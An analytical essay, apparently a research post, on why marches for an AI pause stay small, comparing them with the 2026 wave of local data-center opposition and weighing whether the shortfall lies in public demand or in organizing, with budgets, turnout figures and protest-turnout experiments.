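Many supporters of a pause would say belonging to neither party protects the cause. Organizers can tell Republicans that keeping AI under human control is as much a Republican concern as a Democratic one, and polls support this. A movement that depends on one party also risks losing its members when that party wins, as the antiwar movement did. Public First seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one lead it together.

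A rough calculation suggests that staying neutral between the parties makes a large march harder to achieve. Suppose Democrats and Republicans, counting people who lean toward them, each make up 45% of adults. The 54% of Republicans who think AI is moving too fast would then be about 24% of the country (0.45 × 0.54). If the Democrats adopted the pause and half of those Republicans changed their minds, the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast would fall from 64% to about 52%. To make up for the loss, the remaining sympathizers would have to be about a quarter more likely to march (64 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.23). Party loyalty could easily have that much effect. The share of people disapproving of Trump who joined "No Kings" was dozens of times higher than the share of likely Bay Area pause supporters who joined the July march.

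The march aims for a law or a treaty, though, and tying the demand to one party would do much more harm there. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, which in practice means winning over Republicans. He had an interest in making regulation sound difficult, but he was right about the rule. Ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all of them vote. Trump would also have to negotiate any treaty made before January 2029, and he is unlikely to accept a demand that belongs to his opponents.

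Some Republican politicians have already changed position on AI when their voters were angry enough. Abbott stopped issuing permits for data centers after promoting Texas as a center of AI development, though Public Citizen found that the state still issued some. Donalds came out for state AI rules after Leading the Future had spent more than $2 million supporting him. The message about beating China may also be losing force. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that it "did not resonate at all" where the party needed it. If the pause became a Democratic cause, Republicans would find it harder to change position.

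A close tie to a party doesn't always destroy a movement. Opponents of abortion have been close to the Republican Party for decades, and their January march, which parishes help fill, has continued under presidents of both parties since 1974. The antiwar movement relied more on people who were angry at a president, and most of them stopped protesting when he left office. A pause campaign that joined the Democrats now, before it had its own organizations to keep people involved, would be more like the antiwar movement.

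## The view that opposition is large but aimed at data centers

Opponents of data centers won hundreds of local decisions in 2026 without waiting for either party to adopt their cause. On this view, people do mobilize against AI, but only where it affects their electricity bills, water, land or quiet. They would sooner attend a council meeting about a data center planned nearby, where they can win, than march for a pause out of concern about the technology in general.

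### How large the opposition is

On 3 November 2026, voters in dozens of American communities decided 41 local measures about data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an article on the election-tracking site Ballotpedia. Voters approved 27 measures against data centers, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria, and rejected 13 in favor of them. Six local votes earlier in the year had gone the same way.

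Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, found that the restricting side won on 46 of 47 measures, presumably because he included a few more measures in his count. About 260,000 people voted on them, and 73% of the votes went to the restricting side. The exception in both counts is Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved.

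Measures like these mostly reach the ballot in places where residents have already objected, so 40 out of 41 overstates opposition in the country as a whole. The exit polls don't have that problem. In the CBS News poll, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, including 62% of Republicans. NBC also reported 76%, but American networks have usually shared one exit poll, so the two figures may not be independent. Surveys earlier in the year found 65% to 75% opposed.

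Local governments have acted on this opposition. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reported in October that more than 300 cities, towns and counties had imposed bans or moratoria, while Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) puts the number at more than 500 before the midterms. The two sources probably define a ban differently, since a month of new bans is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In July, New York's governor paused state permits for data centers that draw 50 megawatts or more, about as much as 40,000 homes use. A pause in Texas held up about 1,800 planned centers, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. Maine's legislature came within one House vote of a statewide ban.

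The number of organized groups has also grown quickly. The research group Data Center Watch counted 142 in 24 states for its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covered the two years to early 2025. It found 396 at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later (Fortune, 2026). By the middle of 2026 there were 843, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Growth therefore nearly stopped in the spring, unless the winter's jump came partly from the researchers getting better at finding existing groups.

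Estimates of the money involved vary more. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers projects that opponents blocked or delayed, while Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) covers only cancellations. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the quarterly detail. The newest estimate, in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026), is half of Heatmap's for the same three months.

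| Period | Projects | Value | What it covers | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Not given | $64 billion | Blocked ($18 billion) or delayed ($46 billion) | Data Center Watch |
| All of 2025 | Not given | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed | TechRadar |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed | Data Center Watch |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed | Tom's Hardware |
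| July to September 2026 | Not given | About $130 billion | Canceled | Random Lengths News |
| July to September 2026 | Not given | $64 billion | Halted | McLaren |

Heatmap thinks its total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost. But the total may also include projects that faced local opposition but were canceled for lack of money or power, which would make it too high. Even by the lower figures, the movement against data centers costs the industry tens of billions of dollars every quarter, far more than the marches for a pause do.

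Opponents of data centers, like pause campaigners, have not filled the streets of a big city, but they have turned out a few dozen or a few hundred people in a very large number of places. Tom's Hardware reports that they held 142 protests in 42 states on one July weekend. If each drew 50 people, which is only a guess, about 7,000 took part nationwide. One of the largest hearings with a count, in New Brunswick, New Jersey, drew more than 300, roughly as many as marched for a pause in London the same month. But New Brunswick has only about 55,000 residents. If everyone at the hearing lived there, one resident in 180 came, compared with about one London adult in 23,000 at the march.

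### From a secret agreement to a vote in Menomonie

Menomonie is a city of about 17,000 people in western Wisconsin. UA.News' *Menomonie, US, suspends $1.6 billion data center project*, which draws on reporting by The Guardian, describes how a fight over the project began, grew and ended.

Two city officials signed non-disclosure agreements with a developer in February 2024. In April the city council rewrote its definition of warehousing to include buildings that store and process digital data, which in effect cleared the way for a data center. It is unclear whether council members knew of a specific project when they voted. In a closed meeting in March 2025, they approved a preliminary agreement with the developer, a Delaware company called Balloonist LLC. Most of them did not know which technology company was paying.

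Residents learned of the plan that summer, when it came before an open council meeting. Balloonist wanted 320 acres for a $1.6 billion complex that could use up to 75,000 gallons of water a day. Its consultants promised up to 1,000 temporary construction jobs and 50 to 75 permanent ones, and said they would pay for power grid and water supply upgrades. Residents worried about noise, the grid and their private wells. After the council voted to annex the land and change its designation, residents flooded officials with messages and organized protests.

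Residents wanted the city to refuse the project. Mayor Randy Knaak sent word to Balloonist, the developer, that a data center did not suit Menomonie. In January 2026 the council voted unanimously for separate zoning rules on data centers, repealed the old definition of warehousing and required any developer to apply again. Knaak admitted that the non-disclosure agreements had been a mistake. The residents won about half a year after they learned of the plan, although Balloonist can still submit a new application.

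The dispute in New Brunswick lasted less than two weeks. The proposed data center was small, at 27,000 square feet, on land where the city had planned a public park. The hearing overflowed a room built for 80 people, and a crowd waited outside for the result. The council voted unanimously to remove data centers from the permitted uses and restore the plan for a park.

The city council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February, and opponents gathered enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the November ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still rejected the rezonings, Lundry reports. They may have done so because the land would otherwise have stayed open to other data center developers.

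### Why people turn up

Campaigners in these towns lose far fewer people at each step of the mobilization funnel. In a city of 17,000, news of a project covering 320 acres reaches nearly everyone through neighbors, relatives and coworkers, the people whose invitations work best. The meeting is a few minutes away on a fixed evening. The vote also sets a deadline, whereas a Londoner who agrees with PauseAI UK can always wait for the next march.

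The condition p × B > C is also easier to meet for data center protests. An extra person in a packed council room is one of a few hundred, facing a handful of officials who need local votes, so p is much larger than for a marcher who wants a treaty between Washington and Beijing. B is smaller than the survival of humanity, but it goes to the person deciding whether to attend, who may fear for their well or the value of their house. Neighbors who stay home still get the quiet if the project is blocked, so free riding remains possible, but it matters less when everyone can see who came.

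Opponents of a data center can also identify who is responsible and who can stop it more easily than supporters of an AI pause can. Menomonie's residents could blame a developer and two officials who had signed secret agreements, and they could press a council that had the power to refuse. They didn't know which technology company was behind the project, but the secrecy gave them another reason to be angry. In a national TrueDot.ai survey that Lundry cites, 28% of voters said that politicians who don't listen had affected their vote, while 23% named the data centers themselves.

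The November results suggest that restrictions win more support when the question is concrete. Lundry found that the restricting side averaged 81% where the ballot asked whether people wanted data centers at all, and 79% where it concerned one particular project. The average was 51%, or 57% without Harwood, on five measures that set up a procedure, such as zoning or a public vote on large developments. The comparison is rough because there were so few procedural measures, all in different towns. A Stockton University poll found a similar pattern when it asked the same New Jersey voters about different locations. They split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town.

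A frontier AI treaty is more like the procedural measures than like a proposed data center outside town, which is bad news for pause campaigners. But even a specific site and a council that can reject the project don't guarantee a fight.

For *Putting Social Movements in Their Place* (2012), Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet studied 20 American communities where companies had proposed large, risky energy projects. They included communities whether or not anyone had objected, instead of starting from movements that had become large. Every community had a named project and an official process for approving it, but McAdam and Boudet found little opposition overall, and sustained protest was rare.

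Rachel Wright and Boudet analyzed the same 20 communities and reported that movements emerged in only ten, while the rest stayed mostly quiet. The danger of a project did not explain the difference. How residents saw the project and whether they had the means to organize mattered more. Their views depended on things such as whether the town already had similar industry or badly needed jobs. So a threatened neighborhood is a good place for a protest to start, but a threat does not guarantee one.

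Counts of data center fights can't correct for this, because they include only the projects that met opposition. Heatmap found that developers canceled about half of such projects in 2026, but that figure leaves out every center that a town welcomed or failed to notice. A random sample of 20 proposed data centers would surely show more protest than McAdam and Boudet found over energy projects, but it would probably also include several towns where hardly anyone came to the hearing.

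Something must have changed by 2026, though, to produce so many fights in so short a time. Rising electricity bills are one possible cause. About 80% of people who had lived in the same home for three years told Consumer Reports that their bill had gone up. Opponents have also learned from one another. Data Center Watch describes communities that now share a "playbook", and some have begun to act before anyone proposes a center. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring towns, and Independence County, Arkansas, banned new centers through 2031 out of concern for its water, though neither place had a project to oppose. A few officials made these decisions, so they show that a nearby threat can produce a policy but give little evidence about whether it draws crowds.

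Data Center Watch found that statewide and national groups concerned with energy, water and land had also joined fights that residents began. Jefferson Public Radio reports that energy commentators accuse national environmental funders of paying for groups that look spontaneous, and that a developer in Utah, who had an obvious interest in saying so, claimed opponents had arrived by bus. If these claims were true, data center opponents would have the organizations that pause campaigners lack, and their turnout would be weaker evidence that local grievances can mobilize people.

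### Whether people are objecting to AI

CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good are more likely to oppose a data center in their community. This suggests that some people oppose data centers because they oppose AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent voters' fear of losing their jobs and livelihoods to AI as well as rising energy prices. His position gives him an interest in this explanation.

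The link between worry about AI and opposition to data centers could have other causes. Democrats are more worried than Republicans about AI and also more opposed to local data centers, so party loyalty could explain some of it. Anger at data centers may also turn people against AI. Someone who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill, rightly or not, will probably think worse of the AI it runs.

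People mostly give local reasons for opposing data centers. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* surveyed 1,000 adults in August and asked them to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came first, at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15%. Thirteen percent expressed distrust of AI or its makers, and 10% mentioned utility costs. Data Center Watch's first report had also found mainly local motives, including noise, property values and the loss of green space.

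Many more people named cost when pollsters offered it as an answer. In the TrueDot survey, 23% chose higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, while 15% chose harm from AI and 15% chose strain on the grid. OpenAI paid for that survey, and as a company that builds data centers, it has an interest in finding that people object to their bills rather than to AI. But Reason, a libertarian magazine that defends data centers, interprets the evidence the same way, as does Lundry. He argues that voters can't reject grocery prices, so they reject data centers, the one visible thing they think is making life more expensive.

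Two polls together suggest that dislike of AI itself cannot explain all the opposition to local data centers. In October, 57% of Americans told ABC News that AI was bad for society. Even if all of them opposed a local data center, the other 19 points of the 76% opposed would have to come from people who do not think AI is bad for society. That is a quarter of the opponents, and the true share must be higher because some people who dislike AI would accept a center. The two polls covered different populations, so the figure is approximate.

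If 65% of America's 265 million adults oppose data centers, and 13% of those opponents distrust AI, then about 22 million adults oppose data centers partly because of AI. One of them told the researchers that AI should be "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is nearly what a pause protester would say. A poll could measure this group better by asking half of its respondents about an AI data center and the other half about a building that stores bank records, is just as large, uses as much water and makes as much noise. The difference in opposition between the two halves would show how much the word "AI" adds.

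Data center fights also help show whether pause protests stay small because few people treat AI as a priority. Only 3% of voters told TrueDot that data centers were the most important issue in their vote, ranking them 14th of 15 issues. NBC's October poll found the same 3%, according to Reason. TrueDot's results depended heavily on wording. When it asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, 57% said a lot or some. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and the share fell to 33%. By these measures, data centers matter only slightly more to voters than AI does, yet opponents won almost everywhere. A few hundred people who care a great deal can decide a council vote in a small city, but they can't do much about a treaty.

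Data centers are unlikely to have drawn off enough would-be marchers to explain why protests for a pause are small. Suppose the 843 groups have 50 active members each, or about 42,000 people. The Bay Area has 2.3% of the country's adults, so its share would be about 950. If all of them had instead joined the July march in San Francisco, the crowd would have been about 1,350 at most, a tenth of the 14,000 expected at the "No Kings" rate. The conclusion would change if the groups were ten times larger, but then their hearings should draw thousands of people, and the largest draw hundreds.

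The fights also happen outside the United States, so they can't be attributed to American electricity prices or politics. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* reports that opponents blocked or curtailed more than 70 European projects between January and April, and that Scotland has frozen planning permission for new very large centers. In Seoul, residents of one district had protested for 172 days by mid-August to demand that officials revoke a single building's permit, far more persistently than any pause protest.

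### Projects stopped and projects moved

If new data centers were banned, companies could still train models in the ones they have. But computing power limits what a company can train, so AI should progress more slowly if enough towns refuse new data centers. The size of the slowdown depends on how many of the defeated projects get built somewhere else.

A council that refuses a data center gives up some tax revenue and a few dozen permanent jobs, and the developer can look for another site. Some local governments plainly expect developers to do so. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. If Hermantown had refused, Superior would have been an obvious alternative.

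Construction has kept growing despite the cancellations. Vincent (2026), citing figures from the property company CBRE, describes record data center building in the first half of 2026, with Atlanta overtaking Northern Virginia as the busiest market. Atlanta's rise fits the idea that projects move to friendlier places, though cheaper land and available power could explain it too. The largest technology companies still expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI in 2026, according to Random Lengths News.

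Heatmap estimates that about $1 trillion of planned investment faces serious local opposition. If opponents defeat half of it, as they have so far, much depends on whether that roughly $500 billion moves elsewhere.

- If every defeated project disappears, $500 billion is gone, equal to about seven and a half months of the biggest companies' spending at the 2026 rate.
- If four out of five find another site, the loss is $100 billion, or about six and a half weeks.

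These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because developers spread the cost of a center over several years and the $800 billion covers more than buildings. Even the larger loss would only cause a delay, and companies short of computing power would probably cut less profitable work before the training of their best models. Campaigners who fear that superintelligence will kill everyone would welcome a seven-month delay but would not consider it a pause.

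Some victories also don't last. Pi and colleagues found that success in the 43 disputes they studied was "often partial, reversible, or limited in scope", and that campaigners needed to keep up the pressure after an initial win. Hill County, Texas, was among the first counties in the state to ban new data centers in rural areas for a year, but it rescinded the ban after a developer sued. Companies frustrated by American councils could build abroad, although President Trump threatened after the midterms to penalize those that do, and European residents are organizing against data centers too. Elon Musk responded to the election by writing that data centers in space were "looking pretty appealing right now".

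For the pause campaign, the more useful effect of data center fights may be to change what people think is possible. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, thought that nobody could control what AI did to his job. Someone who sat in an overflowing room while a council voted down a data center has seen an AI project defeated, and has some of the sense of control that most sympathizers lack. It is uncertain whether that will lead people to demand a pause.

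## Is the shortage one of public demand or of organizing?

Opponents of data centers have formed more than 800 local groups in the United States, while the PauseAI groups, which run most of the organized campaign for a pause, had about half a dozen paid staff worldwide in 2025. PauseAI's marches may be small because so few people work on recruiting for them, or because only a few thousand of the millions who want AI slowed would ever march.

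The two answers predict different results when a campaign hires more people. Suppose a paid organizer in London can reach 2,000 new sympathizers a year and costs £50,000 in pay and expenses. If the shortage is one of organizing, those sympathizers are about as willing to march as the Dutch were in 1983, so one in eighteen marches and the organizer adds about 110 people to the crowd. The second organizer and the tenth each add another 110, so each extra marcher costs about £450.

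If the shortage is one of public demand, most of the few people willing to march have already found the campaign, and the first organizer soon signs up the rest. The second organizer then talks to 2,000 people who agree with the campaign but don't want to march. If five of them come anyway, each one has cost £10,000.

Both predictions fit one equation:

turnout = k × effort^β

Here k is a constant and β shows how strongly turnout responds to effort. If organizing is short, β is close to 1, and doubling the effort roughly doubles the crowd. If demand is short, β is close to 0. With turnout and effort at two dates, anyone can estimate it:

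β = ln(turnout₂ ÷ turnout₁) ÷ ln(effort₂ ÷ effort₁)

The estimate is only as good as the assumption that nothing else changed between the dates. Public concern about AI did change.

### Grievances and resources

The idea that movements usually lack organizing comes from resource mobilization theory, which John McCarthy and Mayer Zald set out in 1977 in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*. Sociologists had mostly explained movements by what people were angry about. McCarthy and Zald were willing to assume that every society always has enough discontent to supply a movement. If so, discontent can't explain why some causes draw large protests and others don't, and the explanation must lie in things that vary, such as money, paid staff, volunteers' time, and access to halls, newspapers and mailing lists.

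In "Resource Mobilization and Social Movements" (1977), John McCarthy and Mayer Zald defined a social movement as a set of opinions in favor of changing society, so a movement can exist before anyone has organized it. Polls on AI measure a movement in this sense. McCarthy and Zald called people who share the goal adherents and people who give time or money constituents, and thought an organization's main work was turning adherents into constituents. They also expected much of the money to come from "conscience constituents", who support a cause without standing to benefit personally.

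The theory fits the pause campaign in some ways, since the campaign has many adherents and very little money. But the theory assumes there is always enough discontent to support a movement, and that assumption is weakest when the grievance is new and distant. Anti-nuclear organizers around Three Mile Island got little response from nearby residents until the accident. McCarthy and Zald, who called their theory partial, also allowed that organizations can create grievances by defining a problem for people. If that is true of AI, more organizers would increase public demand as well as mobilize it, and a campaign that seems to lack demand might only have lacked organizers a few years earlier.

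### What the pause groups have had to spend

By their own accounts, the groups began with a few volunteers and very little money. Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 on the chat platform Discord. The group registered as a foundation in February 2024 but could not yet afford full-time staff, according to an early version of its donation page. In the United States, Holly Elmore left her job to organize for a pause on her own. According to *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she lived on a grant and on donations of about $400 to $10,000.

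| Year | PauseAI worldwide | PauseAI UK | PauseAI US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Meindertsma and volunteers | Two people at the first protest | Elmore alone |
| 2024 | A registered foundation run by volunteers | Not given | Three staff by about the end of the year |
| 2025 | Two contractors; about 60 volunteers at a training conference; a paid leadership team from December | Joseph Miller, largely alone at first | Budget of about $290,000 to $300,000 |
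| 2026 | Paid executives and some country organizers; groups in over 15 countries | About £100,000 a year; a director and a deputy | Not given |

PauseAI US's *AMA*, a question-and-answer page for donors, lists $260,000 a year for salaries, about $24,000 for operating costs, and $7,500 to $15,000 for events, which is 3% to 5% of the total. With this budget, the group planned a protest every quarter, monthly flyering and social events, and some lobbying. One gift of $90,000 accounts for nearly all of the roughly $96,000 in the fundraiser's donation record.

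PauseAI says it has spent under $600,000 outside the United States since 2023, an average of about $200,000 a year. In mid-2026 it had money only until October. PauseAI UK had money only until the end of June. Miller commented on *One year of PauseAI UK* that the group's appeal had raised about £5,000 from individuals. Its fundraising page on the donation site Manifund showed a balance of zero.

Other parts of the AI safety field have far more money than PauseAI. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, said it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. Public First, the political network that wants stricter AI rules, spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms. Each sum is more than 60 times what PauseAI has spent in three years, so the movement has not had much of a test.

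PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, said while asking for money that he was more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would let the group build a large movement in under two years. He did not say how large. PauseAI's leaders also report that volunteers arrive faster than they can train them, with about 200 applying every month. This is evidence of an organizing shortage, though 200 applicants a month across fifteen countries is a small number.

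It is also unclear how much of any new money would go to recruiting marchers. PauseAI's roadmap lists a social media director as a use for €200,000. A later plan for about $1 million a year would add two regional organizers, along with directors for operations, policy and fundraising. If invitations from friends work best, as most research on recruitment suggests, the regional organizers would probably bring more people to a march than the social media director.

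### Marchers per organizer

London is the only city where turnout, staff and spending are all known well enough to compare. The table divides each year's spending by the turnout at that year's largest march. The £50,000 for early 2025 is a guess, half of the current budget, and the 2026 staff figure is a range because it is unclear when Miller's deputy, Matilda da Rui, started.

| March | Marchers | Paid organizers | Marchers per organizer | Spending per marcher |
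|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, up to early 2025 | Under 50 | 1 | Under 50 | Over £1,000 |
| London, February 2026, PauseAI's half | 150 | 1 or 2 | 75 to 150 | About £670 |
| London, February 2026, everyone | 300 | 1 or 2 | 150 to 300 | About £330 |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The £100,000 is what PauseAI UK cost in 2026, and the group probably spent less in the year before the February march. That money also paid for much besides protests, including two conferences and an open letter that more than 60 politicians signed. The last row counts Pull the Plug's marchers but none of its organizers. The table also leaves out volunteers, who may do most of the work. PauseAI US has asked volunteer group leaders for 5 to 10 hours a week, so ten of them would work about as many hours as two full-time employees.

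A very large march can cost much less per person. The March for Our Lives against gun violence took place in Washington in March 2018, five weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Four wealthy individuals or couples, including Oprah Winfrey, had pledged $500,000 each. An independent estimate put the crowd at about 200,000, so those pledges came to about $10 a marcher. The true cost was higher, because many others gave money and local groups did much unpaid work, but even five times that amount would be far below London's figure.

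Small campaigns spend a lot per marcher partly because a director costs the same whether 50 people come or 5,000. A clean test of resource mobilization theory would also need money and demand to vary independently, and the March for Our Lives suggests they don't. Donors gave because of the same shooting that made people want to march. A pause campaign that suddenly became popular would probably attract money too, and anyone who later compared budgets with crowds might conclude that the money had caused the popularity.

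### London and San Francisco

Transformer counted a few dozen people at PauseAI's London protest in summer 2025 and about 300 at the peak of the march eight months later. If "a few dozen" means 40, turnout rose 7.5 times. PauseAI UK's staff at most doubled. Counting Pull the Plug as an equal partner, effort rose about fourfold:

β = ln(7.5) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 1.5

For PauseAI's half alone, turnout rose from 40 to 150 while staff doubled, which gives a β of about 1.9. If the shortage were one of demand, β would be close to zero, so London is evidence against that explanation. But doubling the staff probably doesn't fully explain so large an increase. Organizers may become more productive as a crowd grows, and volunteers may have done work that the staff numbers don't include, but it is more likely that more Londoners became willing to march during those eight months.

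Protest turnout has grown about tenfold since autumn 2023. But 60% of Britons already favored a ban on AI smarter than humans that year, so the number of supporters could have grown by at most two-thirds. Nearly all the growth in turnout must have come either from sympathizers who began to care more or from organizers who reached more of them.

Miller gives weight to both public demand and organizing. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, he pictures a bell curve of how much evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI. As AI improves, more people reach their threshold, and he expects this to be the main driver of his group's growth. He sees his task as an organizer as making the most of whatever concern exists at a given time.

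He also describes a recruiting technique that does not depend on public opinion. People sign up for a conference or a talk more readily than for a protest, so PauseAI UK schedules protests close to such events and asks people who register for the event to register for the protest too. He wanted the next London protest to draw at least 600 people, twice as many as February's. Counts of the November march range from "hundreds" in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* to 1,000 in Подмосковье сегодня, so it is unclear whether he met his target.

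The months before that march were close to a natural experiment, because interest jumped while paid effort probably did not. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up in September, when PauseAI UK's guaranteed funding had already run out. If a lack of interest had been the only obstacle, turnout should have risen about as steeply as sign-ups, but it did not. With so few staff, the group could hardly have phoned 20,000 people, so the result fits an organizing shortage. But it also suggests that people were less willing to march than in the Netherlands, because the new supporters marched at no more than about the Dutch rate for ordinary sympathizers. People who have just signed up should march at a much higher rate than that, although many of these supporters lived far from London.

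The crowds at the four San Francisco marches did not keep growing. July's was the largest, September's was tiny, and November's was slightly smaller than March's. Several groups sponsored the July march, and the organizers had a growing list of past marchers to invite. By November the public had also heard about the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's warnings. Whether the shortage was one of organizing or of demand, at least one of these changes should have increased turnout.

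One explanation is that organizers may have put less effort into San Francisco than they had in July. Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»* reports that they had announced rallies in about twenty cities for the November day, including Montreal and Berlin. Another explanation is that they kept asking the same people. A supporter who gave up a Saturday in March and another in July might well skip November, and a campaign that recruits few new people will shrink however hard its organizers work. The hours that went into each march are unknown, so β can't be estimated for San Francisco.

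PauseAI's November march in Paris also seems to have drawn few people from outside the group. Its French branch employs its own staff and has more than a hundred paying members, and the organizers counted about a hundred people at the march. That is about the size of the membership, though the marchers were not necessarily all members.

Some people who want AI slowed doubt that years of small protests lead to large ones. In one online debate, a participant who had joined protests against internet regulation and against Stuttgart 21, a railway station project in Germany, remembered both as large almost from the start. He thought media attention came first and that a protest movement that hadn't grown for many months probably wouldn't. An AI protest organizer replied that such crowds draw on decades of earlier organizing.

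The Stuttgart case partly supports each of them. The weekly Monday protests against the station began in October 2009 with four people, after local opponents had already been campaigning for more than ten years. By 1 October 2010, the day after police used water cannons on demonstrators, at least 50,000 people were marching. That is more than thirteen doublings in under a year, while Miller estimates one doubling every seven months. A protest of four people can become very large, but when that happens, the growth tends to be much faster than anything the pause campaign has had.

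### Experiments on protest turnout

Comparisons between cities can't hold public feeling constant, but experiments can, by giving people different information or offers at random. The best known took place in Hong Kong, where Davide Cantoni, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and Jane Zhang surveyed more than a thousand university students before the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. They asked each student whether they planned to march and how many fellow students they expected to go. The day before the march, they told a random subset how many of the surveyed students planned to go. Afterwards they asked everyone whether they had marched.

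*Protests as Strategic Games* (2019) found that students became less likely to march when they learned that more people were going than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer were. This contradicts the common view, which Bert Klandermans shares, that people are drawn to a march they expect to be large, and their behavior looks much more like free riding.

Evidence from Germany is mixed on whether expecting a larger crowd makes people more willing to protest. Anselm Hager, Lukas Hensel, Johannes Hermle and Christopher Roth ran two experiments before rallies where a right-leaning movement and its left-leaning opponents both planned to turn out. They showed supporters on each side either a low or a high official estimate of the crowds. When supporters expected a larger crowd on their own side, those on the left became more willing to go and those on the right became less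 willing. The expected size of the opposing crowd made no difference. Hager and his colleagues suggest that people on the left had stronger social reasons for attending. The experiments measured intentions, which overstate actual attendance.

The same team also worked with a large European party whose volunteers logged their door-knocking in a phone app. Volunteers who learned that their colleagues planned to do more than expected did less, and the app's records confirmed the drop. It was larger among those with weaker social ties to the party.

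This probably means that pause organizers can't fill a march by announcing that it will be huge. But the Hong Kong march regularly drew tens of thousands, so a student could reasonably think it would manage without one more person. It is harder to think that about a crowd of 300, and a sympathizer who expects an embarrassingly small march may be more likely to come after hearing that it will be bigger. None of the experiments involved a protest that small.

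They also changed what people knew about a protest, whereas an organizer mostly tries to get particular people to come. A later Hong Kong study, published in 2021 by Leonardo Bursztyn and the four researchers from the first experiment, came closer to that. The researchers offered randomly chosen students money to help gather information about the crowd at the 2017 march, which required attending. They also varied how many students in the same major and year received the offer.

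The offer raised attendance on the day. It also raised attendance at the following year's march, but only among students with enough classmates who had also received it. This is good evidence for organizing, particularly for recruiting people who already know each other. A pause group that signs up 20,000 scattered strangers may fill one march and then have to recruit again for the next. Twenty people from one workplace or college course may add more to turnout at later marches than their number suggests.

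Voting experiments show that the way people are asked matters. Alan Gerber and Donald Green randomly assigned about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, to receive a visit, mail, a phone call or nothing before the 1998 election. Visits raised turnout by roughly nine percentage points among the people canvassers reached, mail raised it slightly, and calls from a commercial phone bank had no effect. Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects from visits. Voting is quick and familiar, so a visit would probably do less to raise attendance at a march. But if phone calls and letters barely raise turnout, a campaign that asks people to march only by email has hardly tested whether they are willing to.

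### Training and recruiting

Hahrie Han's *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) compares local chapters that got many members to act with chapters that got few. Han studied two national U.S. associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors, and matched chapters in similar communities so that the type of town would not explain the difference. Over two years, she observed the chapters and interviewed and surveyed their members.

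Some chapters relied on a leader who did nearly everything alone. Others tried to get as many people as possible to take quick actions, such as signing a petition. The most active chapters also recruited widely, but they trained members, gave them real responsibilities, and had them work together. Members who learned to run things then brought in others.

Han's matching can't rule out that eager members produce good chapters. A chapter in a town with thirty keen environmentalists will find it easier to delegate than one in a town with three. Still, PauseAI has built its strategy on her findings. Its leaders want each local organizer to train the next. About 80 people from fifteen countries attended a training conference in Brussels in February 2026, and participants founded a Belgian branch within weeks. PauseAI US says it trains local leaders to hold public events, collect petitions and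 arrange meetings with their representatives.

If trained organizers multiply, money spent in 2026 might produce few marchers that year and many in 2028. A test over a few months would then make organizing look less effective than it is. But organizers multiply only under demanding conditions. If every organizer trained two new ones a year and half of the total then quit, the number would grow by 50% a year (1 + 2 = 3, and half of 3 is 1.5). Twenty organizers would become about 100 after four years. That would be a good result for a small campaign, but still far fewer people than the data center movement already has.

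### A test with random invitations

The direct way to tell the two shortages apart is to ask a random sample of sympathizers to march and see who turns up. A polling firm could survey adults within an hour's travel of central London, giving them the arguments for and against a halt to training before asking for their view. At the 60% support found for a ban in 2023, about 13,300 respondents would yield 8,000 supporters. If the arguments against a pause reduced support to 30%, the firm would need twice as many. Researchers would then divide the 8,000 at random into four equal groups:

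- 2,000 people whom nobody contacts again
- 2,000 people who receive an email about the next march
- 2,000 people whom a trained volunteer telephones or visits, with a reminder the day before
- 2,000 people whom a volunteer invites to a small meeting near their home, and from there to the march as a group

Attendance has to be measured from records, because people who promised to come may later falsely claim they did. Marchers could check in on their phones at the start in return for a free drink or badge, and the polling firm could match the check-ins to its list without giving names to the campaign. People in the uncontacted group who came anyway would check in the same way. Some marchers would refuse to check in, but the comparison would still be fair unless the invitations affected who refused.

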